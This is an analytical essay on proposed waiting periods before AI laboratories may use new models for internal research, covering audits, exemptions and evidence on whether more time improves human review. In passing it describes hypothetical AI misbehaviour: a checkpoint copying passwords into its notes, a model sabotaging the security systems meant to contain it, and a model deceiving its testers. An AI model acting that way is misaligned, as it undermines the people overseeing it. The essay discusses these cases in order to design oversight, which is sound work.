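In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposed in November that laboratories should use only publicly released models for their own research. The wait would have no fixed length and would last until the company released the model. Anthropic, for example, kept Claude Mythos from the public for more than four months, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and under Brinton's rule it couldn't have used the model for research during that time. That post warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. Brinton's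 rule would automatically meet the condition on internal deployment, but it would also give a company that wants a new research tool a reason to release it early.

### Which models have to wait

A rule for "significantly more capable" models needs a baseline. Suppose the rule covers any model that scores at least five points above the baseline on some index, and a laboratory improves its model by two points a month. If the baseline is always the previous month's version, the waiting period never applies, and after a year the laboratory is using a model that scores 24 points higher than the one it started with.

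Wang closes this gap by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait. The third monthly version would be six points better and would have to wait. Her rule covers a whole model family once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable, and it penalises a developer who says a family isn't covered and later finds that it is. A minimum capability level exempts harmless small models. A legislature that adopted Amodei's wording would have to settle the same question, and much of the rule's effect would depend on the answer. Lifland (2026) assumed that Amodei's wait would cover every incremental improvement when he estimated its effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and he called the assumption generous.

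A related problem is whether the wait should restart when a developer repairs a model. Suppose that on the eighth day of a ten-day wait, testers discover that a checkpoint copies passwords into its notes. The developer trains the behavior out, which changes the weights and therefore the hash. If the repaired checkpoint has to wait another ten days, the developer has a reason to leave the flaw alone or cover it with a filter. If the first eight days still count, someone has to judge whether the two checkpoints are similar enough, and a developer could pass off a much larger change as a repair. Wang treats the starting point as adjustable. The clock could start from the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that is "sufficiently similar / representative" of the model the company eventually uses.

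Letting small repairs keep their place in the queue is probably sensible, provided the auditor rather than the developer decides which repairs are small. Testing during training also helps. Wang expects developers to take checkpoints throughout training, so they should find many flaws before the final waiting period starts.

### How an auditor could tell

An auditor can check a hash in seconds, but finding out how people are using the model is much harder. Three of the four rules in the table let staff use a held model for some purposes but not others, so the auditor has to distinguish a researcher who asks it to summarise a meeting from one who asks it to improve the training code. Lifland and colleagues list the ability to recognise when AI is automating research as a requirement for their most ambitious option, which limits a company's total risk. This ability is at least as necessary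 for the nine-month rule.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, designed a record-keeping system mainly to verify limits on how much computing goes to capability research, and they suggest using it for waiting periods too. A company would log all the computing it uses, in hours of processor time, along with details such as the type of work, the person responsible and the model involved. An auditor could then search for research jobs that ran on a model still on hold. Dean and Larsen concede that basic logging wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

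That margin is easier to accept for a limit on computing than for a waiting period. If a company is allowed to use 20% of its computing for capability research and uses 26%, its research goes somewhat faster than it should. If it secretly runs a forbidden model on 6% of its computing, the model could still do a great deal of research, and the rest of the company could use the results. People who can talk to staff and look at the work would have to supplement the records.

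Some outsiders now have this kind of access. METR staff already work inside Anthropic, although nobody has announced that their job includes enforcing the 14-day wait. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

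### Exemptions for safety and security work

The rules treat safety work differently. Amodei would forbid only work that improves the capabilities of future models, so staff could use a new model for safety research or the company's own security from the first day. Wang would let people test the model for safety, but a team that wanted to use it to look for security holes in the company's network would have to wait.

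Her version can delay security fixes. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems after it postponed its next large training run. If a new model could find such holes twice as fast, a ninety-day ban on using it would leave some of them open for longer. But security work gives a model access to the systems meant to contain it, while people are still finding out whether they can trust it. If the model is inclined to sabotage, as Apollo Research fears some may be, an exemption for security work puts it in a very good position to sabotage those systems. The safest default is therefore to exempt work *on* the held model and to make a separate case for each kind of work *by* it. An older model can do much of the security work in the meantime.

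Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. Suppose an agent rewrites the software that runs a company's monitoring models so that they need 30% less computing. The company could classify this as safety work in good faith, but if the same software is used in training, it also makes the next frontier model cheaper to build.

Another of Lifland and colleagues' options would reserve a share of each company's computing for safety. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results, with limited exceptions, so they wouldn't have to judge whether the work was really about safety. A company has little reason to do valuable capability research if its rivals can read it the next day. A waiting period that exempts safety research could also require that research to be published. Security work would have to be an exception to the publication rule, since a published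 list of unrepaired holes would help attackers.

Even safety testing can undermine the rule. To find out whether a model can speed up AI research, testers have to give it research problems. If they ask it to improve the training of a small model, it might find a better method than any the company uses. The company would then have a useful discovery made by a model that isn't supposed to be doing research yet. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover both the model and what it produces during tests.

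Wang's emergency exemption is narrower. The auditor could authorise one named checkpoint, only for responding to one specific incident. A standards or legislative body would then have a fixed time to confirm or revoke the decision. In her example, a harmful model is already causing damage, and its developer has just trained a patched model that could counter it. This use would probably pass the test for time-critical uses.

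### Holding a model and holding a finding

All four rules impose a waiting period on models, which are the tools of research, but not on findings. If an agent running on a ten-month-old model made the arithmetic discovery, a researcher could add the new ordering to the training recipe the next day without breaking any of the rules.

There are practical reasons to hold models rather than findings. A laboratory has a handful of models and perhaps thousands of findings, and people can lock and fingerprint a model file, whereas a researcher can't forget what she has read. Holding a model also delays everything that people would have done with it. But the time condition applies to particular decisions. A wait before internal use gives people time to decide whether to let the model help with research, not whether a finding is sound or whether to change the recipe.

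Wang considered a version that would block the training of the next checkpoint as well as the internal use of the current one, but rejected it for two reasons. Developers would take fewer checkpoints for testing if each one stopped the run. Better methods would also accumulate unused while training was on hold, so the next model trained could be a sudden leap in capability. The second objection is fair, and it applies to any long pause in training during which research continues. It applies less to a wait on individual findings, because these would come off hold a few at a time.

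Anthropic's other delay comes closer to what Wang rejected. The company postponed the pre-training of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the decision, and the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Staff had definite work to do in the meantime. The delay applies only to this training run, and Anthropic hasn't made it a standing rule.

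### Slowing research and making time to think

Amodei describes his waiting period as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). A control rod slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor whether or not anyone is watching the reactor. The delay in Wang's rule is instead meant to allow time for testing. She starts from the idea that a company must test a model for a minimum period before using it.

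Suppose a laboratory finishes a significantly better model every *T* days, and each model must wait *D* days before it may help with research. The newest permitted model is always between *D* and *D* + *T* days old, so its average age is *D* + *T*/2. If *T* is 60, the average age is 30 days with no wait, 44 days with Anthropic's fourteen-day wait, 120 days with a ninety-day law and about 304 days with the nine-month rule.

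Research continues with the older model during the wait, so the laboratory slows down only to the extent that this model is worse than the newest one. Gould and Bostock think the difference is slight for short waits, so they estimate a delay of only about four months. Lifland also wants a longer period, but welcomes the 14-day experiment partly because it lets a laboratory practise the technique.

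The formula contains only calendar time, so the ninety-day law would slow the laboratory just as much if nobody examined the model. Another of Amodei's principles would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. But that requirement is separate, so a legislature could pass the speed limit without it, and the law would then slow research without guaranteeing any deliberation.

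Reviewers can also get time to deliberate without delaying the research. If a laboratory's hardware is busy for the next three weeks, they can spend that time reviewing the recipe for the following run, which will still start on the day it would have without review.

*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) defines "speed" as output per unit of time and "pace" as how that speed is distributed over time. A team whose agents finish 20 changes every day from Monday to Friday has the same weekly speed as one whose agents finish 25 a day until Thursday and stop on Friday while people review the hundred. Only the second team has a deliberate pace, meaning that it has arranged its work to leave time for oversight. When Amodei and the AI Futures Project write of pacing the frontier, they mostly mean reducing its speed, which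 is easy to confuse with deliberate pacing. A law may reduce speed without leaving time for oversight, or the reverse.

### When to pause

Reichel and colleagues argue that the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. In their example, an agent chooses a software component, then writes code and tests that depend on it without asking anyone. A developer who steps in before the choice may not know enough to judge it, while one who reviews the finished work understands the choice much better but may have to redo much of that work to reverse it. The best time to pause is when people know enough to decide and can still act on their decision without much rework.

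This is a proposal, not an experimental finding. It draws on a review of twenty sources about slowing down software development, twelve of them from outside the academic literature. Most of these sources assume that developers write the code themselves and think while they write. When agents write the code, developers no longer get that thinking time as part of the work. The team plans to compare pauses before a decision with continuous monitoring and with review afterwards. The reasoning is still plausible, and it applies to training recipes with little adjustment.

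The invented finding discussed earlier was that putting the hardest arithmetic problems last raises scores by four points. In this version of the example, the finding has two flaws. First, half of the gain is false because some of the test problems had leaked into the training data. Second, the new ordering makes large models confidently make up answers when a question is too hard for them, though small models show no sign of this. The laboratory can accommodate one fourteen-day wait, which it could place at any of three points.

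If the waiting period comes before other agents reuse the finding, the reviewers have the code, the data and the scores of a small model. One of them notices the leaked problems, removes them and repeats the experiment for a few hundred dollars, and the gain falls to two points. Nobody has built on the false number yet. But the reviewers can't discover the bluffing, however long they deliberate, because no model large enough to bluff has been trained with the method.

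If the review happens just before the large training run, agents have already run thirty further experiments based on the finding, and a team has tried the new ordering on a medium-sized model. The reviewers can still catch the leaked problems, but they then have to work out which of the thirty experiments relied on the false score, which might take several days. The medium-sized model also gives a few suspiciously confident wrong answers, so the reviewers ask for a larger trial before they commit the hardware.

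If the waiting period comes before the new model's internal use, the reviewers can question the finished model directly, and the bluffing is obvious. But by then the training run has taken six weeks on hardware that costs $50,000 an hour, or about $50 million. The recipe also contained forty other changes, any of which could be responsible. The laboratory could train the model again without the new ordering, but it wouldn't be sure that the ordering was the cause. It will be strongly tempted to patch the model and carry on.

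The second place is clearly the best for this finding, because the evidence is good enough to reveal both problems and the expensive step hasn't happened yet. Nearly all the waiting periods proposed in 2026 come at the third place or later. They can catch dangers that appear only in a finished model, such as a tendency to deceive its testers, which no review of the recipe could catch. But they come too late to control what goes into the model.

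A laboratory could impose waits at all three places if it varied their length. A day or two might be enough before a finding is reused, since mistakes are easy to correct at that stage and a long hold on every finding would stop most of the research. The longest wait on the recipe should come before the large run. Reichel and colleagues point out that reviews at different stages can't always replace one another, because a careful check of the finished product doesn't make up for a bad decision about what to build.

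### How many days

The numbers in these rules are mostly guesses, but there is a benchmark for how long testing takes. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects what developers and regulators have published about testing times. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, calls "at least 20 business days" appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Under AEF-1, a standard from the same year, the same period is often necessary for substantially novel systems. Of the releases the paper covers, OpenAI's GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented period of outside access. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, worked on it for about three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release.

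The European figure of twenty business days is four weeks. Anthropic's fourteen days include ten business days, and Wang's initial ten days include six to eight, depending on the start day. If the European figure is about right, neither period is long enough for a full evaluation that starts when the waiting period does. Either could be long enough if the evaluators had already spent weeks with earlier checkpoints and only needed to confirm that the final one behaved the same way. Amodei's sixty days include about 43 business days, enough to evaluate the model, repair it and evaluate it again.

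The European figure is a minimum for testing, however, and a company can let its own researchers use the model during the twenty business days it gives evaluators. GPT-5's four weeks likewise came before its public release. A waiting period for research would also have to ban internal use.

Reichel and colleagues cite work on software teams that casts doubt on any universal waiting period, because how much time is enough depends on the situation and people have to keep negotiating it. A milestone would suit this better than a fixed period. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity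 as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would do some good but less than other measures, and warn that a company could manipulate its perplexity score, though less easily than a safety case.

The weakness of any flexible waiting period is that it can be negotiated. Some of the people negotiating over a new model in a laboratory badly want to use it, and they can always argue that the milestone is close enough or that the situation calls for less time. They can't dispute whether a fixed number of days has passed. A fixed period is a crude answer to how long a review should take, but it is a useful minimum, provided that reviewers who need longer can keep holding the model after the period ends.

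## Whether more time improves human review

The fifth premise of the argument for waiting periods is that people who have more time deliberate more and decide better. Time can help a reviewer in three ways. She can spend more hours on the work (deliberation time), reconsider her view during a pause before committing to it, or form an independent judgement before she sees the machine's answer. A rule can easily provide one of these without the others. The best evidence concerns deliberation time, and most of it comes from experts who had less than they needed.

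### Experts with fewer hours

The US Patent Office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application and reduces that number with each promotion. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at the junior grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2.

Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used this schedule to study how the same examiner's decisions change with less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using some 1.16 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The share of applications an examiner granted rose with every promotion. At GS-14, where examiners had about half the hours they had at GS-7, the share was 18.6 percentage points higher. In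 other versions of the analysis, the rise was as small as 10 points.

This is probably because the law presumes an application valid. An examiner who wants to refuse it has to find and explain a ground for refusal, and one who runs out of time has to grant it. Obviousness is the ground that takes the most work, because the examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents and argue that a skilled person would have combined them. Examiners with fewer hours searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections.

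More grants could mean that senior examiners are better at recognising good inventions. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at applications that were also filed with the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar requirements but spend more on each application. The patents that American examiners granted after a promotion cut their time per application were less likely to have also been granted in Europe and Japan.

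Promotion also brings higher pay and more experience, and the last two promotions reduce supervision. But the grant rate also jumped at earlier promotions, where supervision stayed the same. Pay also rises within a grade, yet examiners who stayed at GS-14 for nine years or more ended up with a grant rate over five points lower than when they arrived, perhaps because they had learned to write better rejections in the same number of hours. The estimates depend partly on examiners who spent a while at each grade, so they may apply less well to those who were promoted quickly. The evidence is still unusually strong because it compares the same examiners at different grades, in their real jobs, on a very large scale.

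Patents also show that calendar time can far exceed deliberation time. An application may take several years from filing to final decision, but an examiner spends an average of only nineteen hours on it.

Drug regulation offers evidence from deadlines, which set a maximum time for review rather than a minimum, as a waiting period does. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed drugs under deadlines agreed with the pharmaceutical industry. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs.

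The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter corrected them. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, he put his raw data online with a 151-page memo. In it, he admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings", the most serious kind of safety label, but said the FDA had missed many too. The correction raised the rate for the 226 other drugs from 3% to 5%. Drugs approved near a deadline still did worse, though the FDA had not yet had time to review the new analysis.

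The link survived the correction, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from haste. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that decisions cluster just before deadlines, which is consistent with reviewers hurrying to finish. But a drug with unclear data also takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches. It is also more likely to cause problems later, however carefully it was reviewed.

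A waiting period can create the same problem. If a held result goes into use on day thirty unless somebody objects, day thirty is a deadline for the reviewers, and they will probably do much of their work in the last few days. A hold that lasts until somebody approves the result has no such deadline.

An experiment can separate the effects of haste and difficulty by assigning the speed of review at random. Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* describes a 2015 pilot study in which five radiologists each read twelve scans at their normal speed and twelve of similar complexity at double speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at double speed. The sample was very small, and the researchers asked for a larger study across several hospitals.

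When radiologists choose their own pace, their results vary much less with the time they take. *Computed tomographic colonography* finds that, across 4,862 bowel scans, radiologists who spent longer on the scans they judged normal also found more polyps. But each 16% of extra time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate, so doubling the time would add about 5%. The two studies measured different things, but it is plausible that rushing experts does a lot of damage and that extra time beyond a comfortable pace helps only modestly.

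### Time to question a machine's answer

Reviewers of automated research mostly read conclusions that a machine has already reached. Unlike a radiologist reading a new scan, they see an answer before forming their own, which biases their judgement. Psychologists call this bias anchoring, in which people start from the answer they are given and adjust too little.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether more time makes people anchor less on an AI's prediction. They recruited 47 people online and asked them to predict whether students would pass a class. After some training, each person saw a student's details along with an AI prediction, and was told that the AI was 85% accurate. In 8 of the 36 test questions, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question and couldn't move on early.

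Participants rejected 48% of the planted errors when they had ten seconds and 67% when they had twenty-five. On the other questions, they disagreed with the AI about a tenth of the time whatever the limit, so the extra seconds had not just made them more likely to disagree. However, the researchers had chosen errors that people with this training could catch.

A second experiment, with 479 people, had less encouraging results. This time the AI used seven facts about each student and the people had ten, so they could sometimes see what it had missed. Some groups got 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high.

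| Group | Seconds when the AI was unsure | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw no AI answer | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Saw the answer, equal time for every question | 17.5 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Saw the answer, time varied at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Saw the answer, more time when the AI was unsure | 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| As above, and learned when the AI was unsure | 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

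On questions like those in the third column, what people saw first mattered far more than how long they had. Increasing the time from 17.5 to 25 seconds gained about one point, and telling people that the AI was unsure gained six more. With 25 seconds in both cases, never showing people the AI's answer gained 24 points over showing it.

Another way to weaken the anchor is to withhold the AI's answer for a while. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right three times in four suggested answers. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for it, or answer first and then revise, or wait thirty seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

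When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the three slower designs and 49% for people with no AI. The slower designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that answering first works better than a plain wait. All three let people look at the meal before they saw the suggestion.

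Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, also put the delay before the answer and found that it could help people judge an algorithm's accuracy. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports a series of such studies on simple visual tasks. When the algorithm responded slowly, people followed good advice more and bad advice somewhat less. In interviews, they said they used the wait to think about their own estimate and compare their method with the algorithm's.

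A delay can also reduce how much people trust a machine's predictions, for reasons unrelated to whether they are right. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports this finding from nine studies with 1,928 participants, which Maastricht University summarises in *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*.

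More recent work with a chatbot points in a different direction. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a 2026 experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan, Oded Nov and their colleagues had 240 people do office tasks with a chatbot that answered after two, nine or twenty seconds. People didn't always rate the faster answers higher, and they may have taken a pause as a sign that the AI was thinking. The experiment concerned how people use and rate a chatbot, not whether they catch its mistakes. A result held for thirty days could similarly seem vetted even if nobody has opened the file.

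### What a waiting period supplies

A waiting period automatically includes a pause, but there is little evidence that the pause helps. None of these experiments isolates its effect, because people could keep thinking about the task throughout, and the longest delay was thirty seconds. A reviewer who returns to a training recipe after two weeks might spot an assumption she had stopped noticing, but she might just as easily have forgotten what bothered her about the recipe.

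A waiting period only makes time available for deliberation, so a laboratory could allot review hours by complexity, as the Patent Office does. It might allot two hours for a change to a plotting script and forty for a new training method. Even then, people may not use them. Rastogi and colleagues asked their 47 participants how often they had used all the available time, and only 15 answered "frequently", although nobody could go on to the next question until the time ran out.

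Independent judgement is the most promising of the three and the only one that a waiting period alone doesn't provide. The agent has usually written up its conclusion by the time a hold begins, and the reviewer reads it on the first day. Like Rastogi's participants, she then has more time but has already seen the answer.

A laboratory could fix this by withholding the results until reviewers have written down what they expect. Suppose an agent reports that a model learns arithmetic better if the hardest problems come last. On the first day, two reviewers would receive the question, the code and the data, but not the scores or the agent's write-up. Each would separately write down how large a gain she expects, what might produce a false gain, and how to check for it. One might write "half a point" and "test problems leaking into the training data". After that, they would open the record and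 see that the reported gain was four points. Because this is so much larger than the prediction, they would check for a leak first.

This might take a day, which a team in a hurry would skip, but the hold makes time for it. The reviewers should still see the agent's reasoning eventually. Across all questions in the meal experiment, people found the right ingredient about 57% of the time with AI help and 42% without it.

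### Why extra time sometimes changes little

More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the necessary information. When the AI in Rastogi's second experiment was confident and wrong, even people who never saw its answer were right only 29.8% of the time. The details they were given about the students were probably misleading, and more time to study them wouldn't have changed that.

Radiologists face similar limits. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* lists many causes of error besides workload, including a reader who doesn't know enough to recognise a finding, inadequate clinical information and missing earlier scans. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, which found that speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors.

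Not every minute of an expert's work contributes to the judgement. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), radiologists worked from draft reports written by GPT-4, half of which contained one to three planted errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. The drafts may have mostly saved typing. This was a pilot study and could have missed a moderate increase in errors, so it doesn't show that drafts are safe, but it does give a reason not to treat all hours of review as equally useful.

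Some people don't fully read the material they already have. In a survey at one hospital, *Clinicians' Behavior Toward Radiology Reports*, 43.9% of physicians said they read only the conclusion of a radiology report or skimmed the rest. More than a third admitted that they had more than once made an error that careful reading would easily have prevented. A longer wait would help such readers only if they used it to read the rest of the material.

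The benefit also depends on motivation. The slower designs in Buçinca's experiment helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy it chose the best replacement for the right ingredient 11% of the time with the slower designs, up from 2% without them. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on bad advice, so a laboratory that chooses a procedure by asking reviewers which they prefer may well choose the least useful one.

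The flat overall scores in the last column of the table look like the strongest evidence against extra time, but they are a poor measure of what a waiting period is for. Rastogi and colleagues split accuracy into two parts, which in simplified notation is

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the chance that the AI is right, *a* is the chance that the reviewer accepts a right answer, and *b* is the chance that she accepts a wrong one. Suppose *p* is 95%, *a* is 90%, and extra time cuts *b* from 52% to 33%, as it did for the planted errors in the first experiment. Accuracy then rises only from 87.9% to 88.9%. If the extra time also led reviewers to reject one more of every hundred right findings, that gain would disappear.

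But out of 1,000 findings, the number of wrong ones that reviewers accept falls from 26 to about 17. Rejecting a good finding usually means the laboratory has to run another experiment, while accepting a bad one may spoil a training run worth tens of millions of dollars. Extra time can therefore be very valuable to a laboratory even if its reviewers' overall score doesn't improve.

### How far this applies to AI research

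Patent examination is the closest match. Examiners are technical experts who check other people's claims against a large body of earlier work, and an application about AI gets between 23 and 45 hours, a realistic amount for a serious review of a research finding. A laboratory that lets results through by default also reproduces the presumption of validity, so its reviewers will probably err in the same direction when they run short of time, approving what they have no time to refute. (If results stay locked by default, the same shortage produces a backlog instead.)

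Unlike a patent examiner, who decides whether an invention is new, a research reviewer has to decide whether a finding is true. That is harder to settle by reading, but the reviewer can run the experiment again, which the examiner cannot do. Some of the value of a long hold therefore comes from the new evidence people can collect during it, if they have the computing power. None of the studies of patents, scans or online quizzes measured this value.

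Drug approval resembles the decision to deploy a new model. Some side effects appear only once many people take a drug, and some faults appear only in a large model or after long use. More review time can't reveal either, although it may let reviewers notice that the evidence is too weak to rule them out. The scan studies apply least to AI research, because a radiologist needs only minutes to look for familiar kinds of abnormality, while a flaw in a training method may be of a kind nobody has seen before.

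The experiments on AI advice study the task most like the reviewer's, but under the working conditions least like hers. Most of the participants were amateurs earning about $10 an hour for decisions that took seconds, and the AI was often wrong. Today's agents are right more often and give more persuasive arguments, so reviewers have more reason to trust them and fewer chances to practise catching their mistakes. Experts know more than these participants did, but this helps only if they use their knowledge before adopting the agent's view.

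A laboratory could test most of this on itself. It might take sixty finished findings, plant a realistic flaw in twenty, and randomly assign each finding to a two-hour or a ten-hour review, with half the reviewers writing down their expectations before they open the record. It could then count the flaws caught and the sound findings wrongly rejected under each condition, to see whether the hours or the order of reading mattered more. If reviewers caught no more flaws in ten hours than in two, the laboratory would know that a longer hold needs to be combined with something else, such as computing time for repeat experiments.

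## When results arrive faster than people can review them

A longer waiting period doesn't increase the number of results that reviewers can read properly each day. Suppose ten reviewers can each do four hours of careful reading a day, for a total of 40 hours. If a proper review takes two hours, they can review 20 results a day. If the agents produce 100 results a day, the reviewers can either read 20 properly and ignore the rest, or spend an average of 24 minutes on each.

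A waiting period seems to offer a way out, because each result now stays on hold for weeks. But the reviewers have to divide those weeks among all the results on hold. Little's law, a theorem about queues, gives the number:

results on hold = results arriving per day × days each result waits

| Length of wait | Results on hold | Reviewer hours during the wait | Time per result |
|---|---|---|---|
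| 1 day | 100 | 40 | 24 minutes |
| 14 days | 1,400 | 560 | 24 minutes |
| 90 days | 9,000 | 3,600 | 24 minutes |

These figures are for reviewers who work every day. If they take weekends off and the agents don't, they have about 17 minutes per result.

A waiting period can therefore restore deliberation only if

results per day × hours per proper review ≤ number of reviewers × hours each has per day

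In the example, the left side is 200 hours and the right side is 40, and the length of the wait appears on neither side. The length matters only when reviewers can keep up on average but results arrive unevenly. Suppose a batch of experiments ends on a Monday with 200 results, and nothing else arrives for two weeks. The reviewers need ten working days to read them all, and a fourteen-day wait contains exactly ten. With a two-day wait, most of the results would go into use before anyone had read them.

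If results always arrive faster than people can review them, the outcome depends on what happens when the wait ends. If results go into use unless somebody objects, 80 a day will be used without review. If they stay locked until somebody approves them, the backlog grows by 80 a day. After thirty days it reaches 2,400 results, and the newest will wait another 120 days for review. Few laboratories would tolerate that for long, and the easiest way to shorten the queue is to approve results without reading them.

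Two hours per review may also be too low an estimate. A senior patent examiner gets 23.4 hours for an application about AI. At that rate, the ten reviewers would review fewer than two results a day.

The shortage of reviewers' time is much less severe under the 2026 rules, which apply the waiting period to models instead of findings. If a laboratory finishes a new model every sixty days and its ten reviewers do nothing else, they have 2,400 hours to review each one. That may well be enough to evaluate the model, but not to check the thousands of findings that went into it.

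### The decision-window test

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar test for software security. An organisation should require a person to approve each action only if the decision window, the time before the action has to happen, is longer than a competent reviewer needs. If it is shorter, the machine should act alone within limits that a person has set in advance, and the organisation should check a sample of its actions afterwards. To find out whether reviewers have enough time, he suggests comparing the median review time with the window and watching the length of the review queue.

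A fourteen-day wait easily passes the first comparison because the median review takes two hours. If reviewers rushed and the median fell to 24 minutes, the wait would pass by an even wider margin. The comparison misses the shortage of review time because it covers only one decision at a time, and the shortage comes from the number of decisions.

If results stay locked until someone reviews them, a shortage of review shows up as a growing queue. But if results go into use by default on day fourteen, the queue stays at 1,400 no matter how few are read. A laboratory that watched only these two numbers could conclude that review was going well. It would also need to know what share of the results leaving the hold had been fully reviewed, which is 20% in the example.

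Ghanem's other indicators would help here. He recommends planting known faults and measuring how many the reviewers catch, and comparing how often they overrule the agents with how often the agents are wrong. If agents are wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who has approved 500 results in a row has probably approved about 25 wrong ones.

### Review of AI-written code

No figures are available for throughput and review capacity inside the laboratories, so the best evidence is a study of open-source AI projects by Bodkin and colleagues. They counted what human reviewers wrote about proposed code changes on GitHub, excluding comments by bots, and followed each change for eight weeks after submission. The study covered 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

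The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. About 17% of changes showed traces of AI, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Reviewers still looked at most changes but wrote much less per line of code. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the study's monthly totals.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
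|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a second person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter. Most of the drop in comments per line came from changes getting much longer while reviewers seem to have kept leaving roughly one comment per change. A laboratory that counted only the number of changes reviewed would miss this drop.

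Review by a second person was least common for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in one quarter. Their share of merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. A second person reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024 but 20% by June 2026. Part of that fall comes from newer projects joining the data, since the review rate was still 44% in projects active throughout. Bodkin and colleagues selected these accounts by volume alone, so nobody knows how many ran on AI.

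Comments are a rough measure of reviewers' attention. Reviewers may write less because the code is cleaner or because an AI reviewer has already flagged the obvious problems. The line counts also include automatically generated files, and frontier laboratories may review differently from open-source projects. Still, the decline is what one would expect when output grows faster than the number of people reading it.

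Some laboratory employees describe something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who, on days when everything breaks, realises "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His pseudonymous colleague roon said there was no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read the output of another, and that people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. These are only three people, and Selsam was writing a personal statement about the risks of AI, so their accounts may not be typical.

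Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck, whereas METR found no obvious bottleneck at the company for the next year. Both could be right, because review slows research only if a laboratory refuses to go ahead without it. A laboratory that reviews less of each change can double its output without being slowed down. The absence of a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are keeping up.

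The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks a human bottleneck is good and essential for staying in control. He doesn't think people need to take part in every task, as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. A laboratory would still have to decide where those points should be.

### More reviewers, or fewer things to review

The laboratory in the example would need fifty reviewers instead of ten to give each of its 100 daily results two hours of review. If throughput doubled, it would need a hundred. Competent reviewers are also the people best able to do the research, so each added reviewer means one fewer researcher. A larger group of reviewers also makes it harder to keep a held result secret.

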